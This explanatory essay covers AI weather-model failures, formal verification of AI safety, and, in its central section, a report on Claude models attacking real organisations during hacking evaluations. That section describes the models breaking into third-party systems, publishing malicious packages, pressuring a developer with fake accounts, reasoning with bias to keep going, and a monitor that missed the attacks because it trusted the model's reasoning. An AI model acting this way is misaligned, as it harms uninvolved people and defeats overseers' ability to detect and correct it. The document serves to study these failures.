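### False rain from a change in soil moisture

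An input can fall outside a network's domain of validity without being extreme. ECMWF (2026) describes a fault its staff called "Rain Pox", in which AIFS predicted blobs of rain far from any real weather system. The network had learned to predict rain from soil moisture, although the influence runs mainly from rain to soil. This caused no obvious trouble until ECMWF updated its physics-based model, which changed the soil moisture values AIFS received. Staff corrected those values and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

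### Simulated storms and added physics

Developers can give more weight to rare events during training, but this doesn't help with events missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extremes from physics-based simulations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to generate such storms. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it into a storm resembling Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

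Sun and colleagues' results suggest that training on simulated storms stronger than any observed could help, since FourCastNet predicted Category 5 storms fairly well when its training data included strong storms. But a network trained on simulated storms can learn the simulator's errors, and there are no observations of storms that strong to check the simulations against. Sun and colleagues add that developers still need a way to insert artificial storms into realistic global weather without causing false predictions elsewhere.

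Hybrid models combine physical equations with neural networks, which may help them extrapolate. Developers can also train a network to respect physical laws. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the air. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The broken balance therefore does not explain why only the version trained without strong storms failed, and training the network to respect it might not correct the failure.

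Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models in parallel. The Hurricane Center already does this, and its specialists decide how to combine the forecasts. Most AI models still need physics-based models for training data and starting conditions, so they could not yet replace them completely.

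## Claude models that treated the real internet as a simulation

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Data from a simulated attack, meant for tests and training, had got into the computers that handled live warnings. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. The mistake was to assume that data on the live system came from live sensors. The Moon had confused the equipment at Thule because nobody had planned for it, but these simulated missiles looked exactly as the designers expected missiles to look.

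In 2026, several Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. Their developer, Anthropic, gave them hacking exercises that it believed were isolated from the internet. The exercises were in fact connected to it, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations, usually while describing those systems as part of the exercise.

### An exercise with an open connection

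In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent gets a fictional scenario and a target machine, which it has to break into to retrieve a piece of secret information called the flag. Before releasing a model, developers use these exercises to measure how well it can attack computer systems. The firm Irregular built the exercises used in this case. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. The prompt did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the exercises were meant to measure their full ability.

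In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search had missed some runs, and on 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

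| Model | Runs | What it did | How it judged the systems it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took and altered user data at a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but in scope |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
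| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a third party's system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |

Three of the incidents began after the assigned task had stalled. Opus 4.7 had failed to break into its target, and the research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it.

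### How each model judged its surroundings

Mythos 5 was trying to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. When it met a check meant to block bots, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

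The date was correct. A language model learns about the world from text collected before its training ended, so its information about the present is probably always somewhat out of date. In a later stress test, a Claude model explicitly reasoned that 2025 was the real year and that a 2026 date was suspicious. Hakuto-R's filter similarly rejected a correct altitude reading because it disagreed with the filter's estimate.

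The research model examined the question more closely. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether its internet was real, and ran experiments to check. It found a genuine security certificate, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing, and some replies came back faster than it thought possible. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet with the date set in the future. When it later found other machines near its unresponsive target, it mistook them for other contestants' targets.

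A perfect replica of the internet was implausible from the start, because hardly anyone would copy all of it for a hacking exercise. But no experiment from inside could have ruled one out, just as the measured water levels could not show which groundwater model was right.

Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it had reached a real company's website, and referred to the people in its database as real users. It assumed the company was in scope because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. When investigators later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, it said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it was authorised to access the system. The model's error was about permission, so better evidence that the company was real would not have corrected it.

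The early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated either. It treated the attacks as aimed at machines connected with the exercise in 87 percent of its reasoning passages, and considered that the machines might belong to someone else in only 1 percent.

### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). The models' belief was false but arguably reasonable given the prompt. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real.

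By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It still thought the set-up had contributed. The full assessment in September confirmed both faults, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also said that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because its only evidence was Claude's own statements.

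If a false belief caused the attacks, a model that learns its targets may be real should stop, whereas a reckless model would carry on. The investigators could test which diagnosis was right by returning to a point in a transcript, changing what the model saw, and running the model again from there.

### The same evidence without its context

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed fresh copies of the model each output from its tools, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about only 1 percent. The gap was smaller for the research model over the period when it was debating whether the system was real. Its fresh copies judged 66 percent of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system,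 compared with 31 percent in the original run.

Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies didn't know that the prompt had described a simulation without internet access, and anyone who has been told that should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulated one. After n independent clues, the odds that the internet is real are

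2ⁿ : 99

Seven clues make it slightly more likely than not that the internet is real, and ten raise the odds to about 10 to 1. In practice, the clues are not independent, since one very good replica would explain many of them. Even so, a sound reasoner should doubt the simulation more as clues accumulate.

Mythos 5 expressed fewer doubts as it worked. The investigators stopped its transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by its 250th action and to near zero around its 1,400th, when it published the package. It rose back to about 30 percent only near the end, after the software had condensed the record of the model's earlier steps.

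The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. When the investigators described its answer as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent, even though the evidence was the same. Other changes in a question's wording also affected the answers, so the percentages are rough.

### Replays with altered evidence

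The table shows what happened when the investigators changed the transcripts themselves.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the registry was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never went ahead by that route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
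| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, nearly always only to read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Never stopped within ten actions, compared with 5.5% before |
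| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | Always stopped |

The first row is the best evidence of recklessness, because the change affected what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings but not what it did. This result doesn't prove that the model knew it was attacking real systems. It mentioned that possibility in 88 percent of replays, but it may have thought it remote each time.

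Even a small chance that the target was real should have mattered. In one replay, the model put that chance at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 percent when the investigators asked why it was going ahead. In 56 percent of all such exchanges, it fell back on saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or scaled back. Stopping by mistake would lose only one test result, but an agent that goes ahead whenever the chance is 2 percent will attack a real bystander about once in every 50 such decisions, and developers run these exercises thousands of times.

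Opus 4.7 responded much better to information about permission, so the operational explanation from July fits its case fairly well. A prompt that named the permitted targets might have prevented the attack.

The replays also undermine July's encouraging sign. When the research model was replayed for up to ten actions from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the chances are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. However, when the investigators gave the model a way to end the task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

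In another experiment with Mythos 5, the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40 percent when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

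All of these replays start from a transcript in which the model has already gone a long way towards an attack, so some of the harmful behaviour may simply be a continuation of that earlier behaviour. In the longer replays, another Claude model also invented the outside systems' responses.

### A test with deliberate internet access

Misconfiguration does not explain a separate case in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Mythos 5 on its own hacking exercise and deliberately connected it to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained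 it.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays, adding a warning to the model's notes before the attack began that real people could be harmed reduced its attack rate from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Its reasoning sometimes described the developers as part of the simulation.

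AISI independently reached a similar conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often acknowledged that it could cause harm and went ahead, even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. This supports the September diagnosis better than any of Anthropic's own experiments, because a different organisation found it in a different test.

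### What the model's internal activity suggests

The investigators also examined Mythos 5's internal activity for signs that it doubted its own statements. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns the activity at a given point into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19 percent) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares the activity with the pattern that usually precedes a particular word. Patterns for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

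Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second produces only single words. Some of the descriptions also have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may only be a summary of the text, since the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated. As with the probes of networks that predict orbits, finding information inside a network does not show that the network used it. The evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was dishonest.

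### A simulated copy of the mistake

To test whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built an exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The exercise ran on a realistic simulated internet, with an automated auditor playing the part of the outside world. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person.

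| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 stands out, but the rates do not fall steadily with newer models. Opus 4.7 did better on this test than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it had attacked a real company in four runs. Its mistake in those runs was about permission, and this test may not reveal that kind of mistake because the models mostly err about what is real.

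The two newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. That statement was true in this test, unlike in the original incidents. The models may have correctly inferred it from flaws in the simulation, such as human messages that read as if a language model had written them, or they may have used it as an excuse to continue. The test can't easily distinguish these explanations, so the 31 and 33 percent rates may overstate how often these models would attack real systems.

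The error could also go in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects a test may behave more cautiously than it would on the real internet. A low rate would then partly reflect the model's recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that in a later Anthropic test, the newest models raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, and the researchers could not tell whether suspicion or training had made them careful.

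Replaying the real transcripts with newer models avoids some of these problems because most of the evidence is genuine. The method is related to OpenAI's prediction of model behaviour from replayed conversations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 generally held back more often than the original models did, except on the research model's transcript, where Opus 5 almost always went ahead. But each replay at these decision points covered only one turn, and the model had to continue from another model's actions.

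### Where the habit may come from

Many of the environments developers train agents in are simulations, so an agent that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards assuming the same whenever they are uncertain. The assumption is false when a model is acting on the real internet.

Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or program was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. These episodes became rarer as training went on, so training did not obviously reward them. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

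Anthropic identified one decision that it now regards as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of the model on a wider set of such tasks. In simulated scenarios, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

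### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic uses other AI models to read transcripts and flag dangerous behaviour. When it tested one of these monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. It concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was being done. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

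Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions alone looked too much like an ordinary exercise. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, caught these incidents reliably, but the company built them after it knew what to look for.

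### Outside scrutiny

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Two of its later publications on Anthropic concern other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own August report. A November study examined how Anthropic uses AI in its research, and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

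Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Its September account is less favourable to them than its July account, which is some reason to trust it, and outside researchers can check part of it because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. Some critics are less interested in what the models believed. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint, and that companies using such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire".

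### Telling an agent what it may do

After the incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Irregular's exercises relied on such a claim. The claim was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat everything they reached as simulated. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

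An agent still has to judge whether an instruction applies. A model convinced that it is inside a replica can decide that the replica isn't the internet. One of Anthropic's stress tests produced a similar argument, that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry. In the experiment with reminders, Mythos 5 also often disregarded a clear limit after a few turns. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to use a monitor that ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

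## Proofs of safety that rest on a model of the world

A developer can tell an agent to stay within a limit and monitor it, but neither guarantees that it will comply. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically, before an AI system acts, that it can't cause certain kinds of harm. Smith argued in 1985 that such a proof relates a program only to a model of the world. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, so there is now a record of how verified software fails.

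### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A test runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers every pair by reasoning from the program's rules, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. In a machine-checked proof, a second program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. The proof establishes that every run of the program meets its specification if the assumptions hold.

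The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, seL4's developers finished a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code follow a precise description of what the kernel should do. They note that the proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data. On some processors, they have also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

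seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the developers take for granted:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 handwritten lines on ARM processors are correct.
- **Hardware.** Nobody has tampered with the machine, it runs within its operating conditions, and it behaves as the formal model predicts.
- **Hardware management.** The kernel handles the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly, and they don't affect the kernel's behaviour.
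- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel correctly and put it into a consistent starting state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved the conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally, but the proof checker can't tell whether they thought of every condition.
- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
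- **Side channels.** The model includes every route by which secret information could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this assumption.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long another program's work takes. The proof shows only that secrets don't leak through the kernel's stored data.

The developers also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker works. They think these two assumptions are much less likely to cause trouble than the items in the list.

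With such a list, a reviewer has to examine only about 1,500 lines of code and a few statements about hardware, instead of the whole kernel. But no proof about software can establish the statements about hardware, so somebody has to check them on real machines.

### Memory that changes when a program reads nearby data

Programmers normally assume that reading from memory changes nothing and that writing changes only the address written to. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that both assumptions are false for ordinary memory chips.

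A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer restores every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the computer opens it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. If the computer rapidly opens and closes one row many times, some cells in nearby rows leak faster and can lose their value before they are next restored. Researchers have caused errors with as few as 139,000 openings. A computer can open a row about every 50 nanoseconds, so this takes about 7 milliseconds.

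Researchers tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found errors in 110, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. They also wrote a short program that needed no special privileges and alternated between reading two rows of memory. On one Intel computer it changed 22,871 bits in a two-gigabyte module. A version that kept reading from a single row changed none, because the row stayed open.

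On a machine with such memory, a program could alter data belonging to another program or to the kernel, even while the kernel ran exactly as its developers had proved it would. The proof would still be valid, but the machine would not satisfy the proof's assumption about hardware. The researchers thought an attacker might even take control of a computer this way, though they left building such an attack to later work.

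Manufacturers had known since the first commercial chips of this type that neighbouring cells can interfere with each other, and they tested for it. The usual rules described older memory well, but became less accurate as manufacturers packed smaller cells closer together, while the software that relied on those rules stayed the same.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues proposed that every time a row opens or closes, the computer should refresh its neighbours with a small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the chance that a row opens 139,000 times without a given neighbour being refreshed is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. This figure depends on a measurement, because 139,000 was the lowest count that caused an error in the modules tested. If a later chip's cells failed after 5,000 openings, the chance of reaching that count without a refresh would be about 0.7 percent.

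### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Verified software can also fail because of more ordinary mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The systems' developers had proved that the copies stay consistent, under a precise definition of consistency. The researchers read the code, tested it under conditions such as duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

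| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the proving program had crashed |
| Code at the boundary with unverified parts | 11 | A Verdi server expected every client request to arrive in one piece |

The boundary code connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the users. Nine of its 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. Chapar used a procedure designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the first. A Verdi server could also run out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. This failure occurred in code generated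 from the verified part, because the proof did not cover memory use.

To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers changed seven lines of the program so that the servers would execute duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If the program handled payments, it could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, since they had never meant the specification to guarantee that duplicates would be ignored, but they added a comment saying so.

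The fault in the tools was potentially worse. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. The build tool did not detect the crash message and reported that the program had passed. It would have passed any program, even one containing an obviously false assertion.

The proofs did prevent one important kind of error, mistakes in the protocols by which the servers agree with one another. Programmers find these protocols hard to get right, but the researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the verified ones. They counted 12 such mistakes in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, though the comparison is rough because those systems had many more features and users. Among the verified systems, IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its boundary code. Its developers had proved that every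 message would fit into a network packet, while oversized messages made Verdi's servers crash.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests check the specification, the tools and the boundary code, not the verified code. One test deliberately breaks the program and checks whether the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the specification is probably missing something.

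### A proposal to prove AI systems safe

In these examples, developers wanted to know whether software would behave correctly inside a computer. For many AI systems, the possible harm lies outside the computer, so a proof of safety has to include a description of what the system's actions would do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such proofs from three parts:

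- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The 17 researchers behind the proposal include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in AI. They argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. Ruling out rare failures also takes a very large number of tests. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without failing, so the researchers are too optimistic when they suggest that a car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less often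 than that. Ruling out a rate of one failure per million miles with 95 percent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the network or each of its outputs passes the verifier's check. People do need to understand the world model, but that may be easier. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

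The proposal covers uses that range from modest to very ambitious. An AI system that translates programs between programming languages needs a world model that covers only the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. A household robot needs a model of different homes and their layouts. At the ambitious end, a system that designs ways to stabilise the climate would need a model of the climate under each intervention. In every case, the model should include "all potential future effects" relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate them. This is the hardest condition to meet, because people can't model an effect that nobody has thought of, or list it among the model's omissions.

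### From modelled risk to real risk

The size of the problem can be calculated. If the verifier proves that the modelled risk of harm is no more than some number, the real risk satisfies

real risk ≤ modelled risk + d

where d is the total variation distance between the model and the world. In the earlier discussion of learned models, this distance compared predictions one step ahead. Here it compares the probabilities of everything that might happen while the system runs. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any single event. "The system causes harm" is one such event, so its real probability can exceed the modelled one by at most d.

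| Modelled risk | Distance between model and world | Limit on the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1.0001% |
| 0 (complete proof) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.0101% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0002% |

If the modelled risk is one in a million and the distance between the model and the real world is 0.01, the guaranteed upper limit on the real risk is about 1 percent, ten thousand times the modelled risk. Further work on the proof barely changes this limit, but a more accurate model lowers it substantially.

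The limit describes the worst case, in which the whole mismatch makes harm more likely. If the model is wrong only about harmless details, the real risk could still be close to one in a million. But the worst case is a sensible guide when an AI system searches for high-scoring actions, because it may choose ones the model is wrong about, and when there is an attacker, who will look for such actions deliberately.

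Engineers also need evidence that d is small. If the model omits an event that happens once in a million runs, they would need about three million independent runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, as many as they would need to test the AI system directly. With a model, though, they can reuse the same observations for the next AI system, provided that it acts in similar ways. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that developers would pay for much of the work only once, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests for every new system. A well-tested scientific theory can also support predictions about events too rare to observe directly.

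The proposal contains a simple formula of its own for the effect of an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the error probability is one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and 37 percent over 10,000. A 99 percent guarantee over 10,000 steps requires an error probability of about one in a million per step. A developer can therefore strengthen the guarantee by approving the system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues.

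### Objections and replies

Critics of the proposal point out that a proof about symbols does not guarantee an outcome in the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, used formal verification on electronics that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain design errors, but it did not guarantee that the parachute would work, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. Critics argue that if anyone can prove at most an estimate about a physical system, based on a rough model, then nobody should call it a guarantee.

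Dalrymple and colleagues would accept much of this, since they define their guarantee relative to the world model. They reply that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. seL4's list of assumptions shows how useful that can be. But this doesn't justify a one-in-a-million figure for the real world. A user who sees only the modelled risk could be more confident than one who knows that the system has only passed some tests.

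They also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful outcome in advance and so requires a much more complete model.

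Critics also doubt that anyone can model the most serious threats. One of the proposal's examples is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could help to produce a pathogen or poison. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a notable achievement, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says this approach demands "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

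The proposal addresses this by starting with properties that can be proved with little knowledge of the world. A DNA synthesis machine that provably won't make the pathogens on a list has to compare sequences but doesn't have to predict disease. Other examples are a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted place. These guarantees seem achievable and useful, though each is much narrower than safety from AI. The DNA machine, for example, would still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from its list.

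**Cautious models.** A world model can describe what people might do without predicting what they will do. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from the path of a self-driving car that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Instead of guessing whether the pedestrian will step out, the designers assume only a maximum walking speed. The car is certain to have stopped before the pedestrian reaches its path if

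car's speed ≤ 5 × 2 / pedestrian's maximum speed

If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres per second, and the car's reaction time is ignored, the car may drive at 12 kilometres per hour, and the safety guarantee holds whatever the pedestrian does within that limit. To allow for someone running at 6 metres per second, the car has to slow to 6 kilometres per hour. A child on a skateboard could exceed either limit. More caution makes the guarantee hold more often but makes the car less useful, and the guarantee still covers only the kinds of variation that the designers included.

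The verifier can handle uncertainty about the model itself in the same way, by checking the system against many possible models, weighted by how well each fits the evidence, and reporting a higher risk when they disagree. This helps only if at least one of the models is close to the truth, because they can all be wrong in the same way, as groups of neural networks can.

The proposal also recommends checking the world model while the system runs. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup is needed because a car, for example, still has to stop safely after its main controller is switched off.

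A monitor can detect problems its designers didn't foresee, as long as they affect something it measures. But it has to detect them in time, and the backup has to work when the model is wrong. Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar and inertial measurements disagreed, but its designers had planned for the wrong fault. The memory errors Kim described would not trigger any alarm unless the computer checked its stored data. A monitor is also of little use against irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen.

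Finally, the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that replacing general AI with formally verified tools would be uncompetitive. This objection applies to anyone who wants to develop only systems with proofs. It is weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose proofs as one of several kinds of protection and also support tests that take less effort.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

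The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. David Dalrymple was its original director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised version of the programme's founding document, that the programme began in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools, and decided to improve the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency made this change because general AI systems had advanced so quickly. The agency also cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to produce a general-purpose method for building safeguarded AI.

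By mid-2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described a programme with two priorities: building a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and using them in cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, another of the proposal's 17 researchers, had become director, and Dalrymple a technical adviser.

ARIA says it still believes in the original vision and attributes the change to progress in AI, not to the critics' arguments. Even so, the new focus avoids their main objection. In cybersecurity, much of the environment is other software, which follows exact written rules. A world model for a program that handles passwords can be far more accurate than one for a household robot, although the model still has to include the program's hardware and users.

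### What cheaper proofs would change

Writing proofs about software has been slow work for specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of it. People wouldn't need to trust those systems, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof, however complicated the search for it was.

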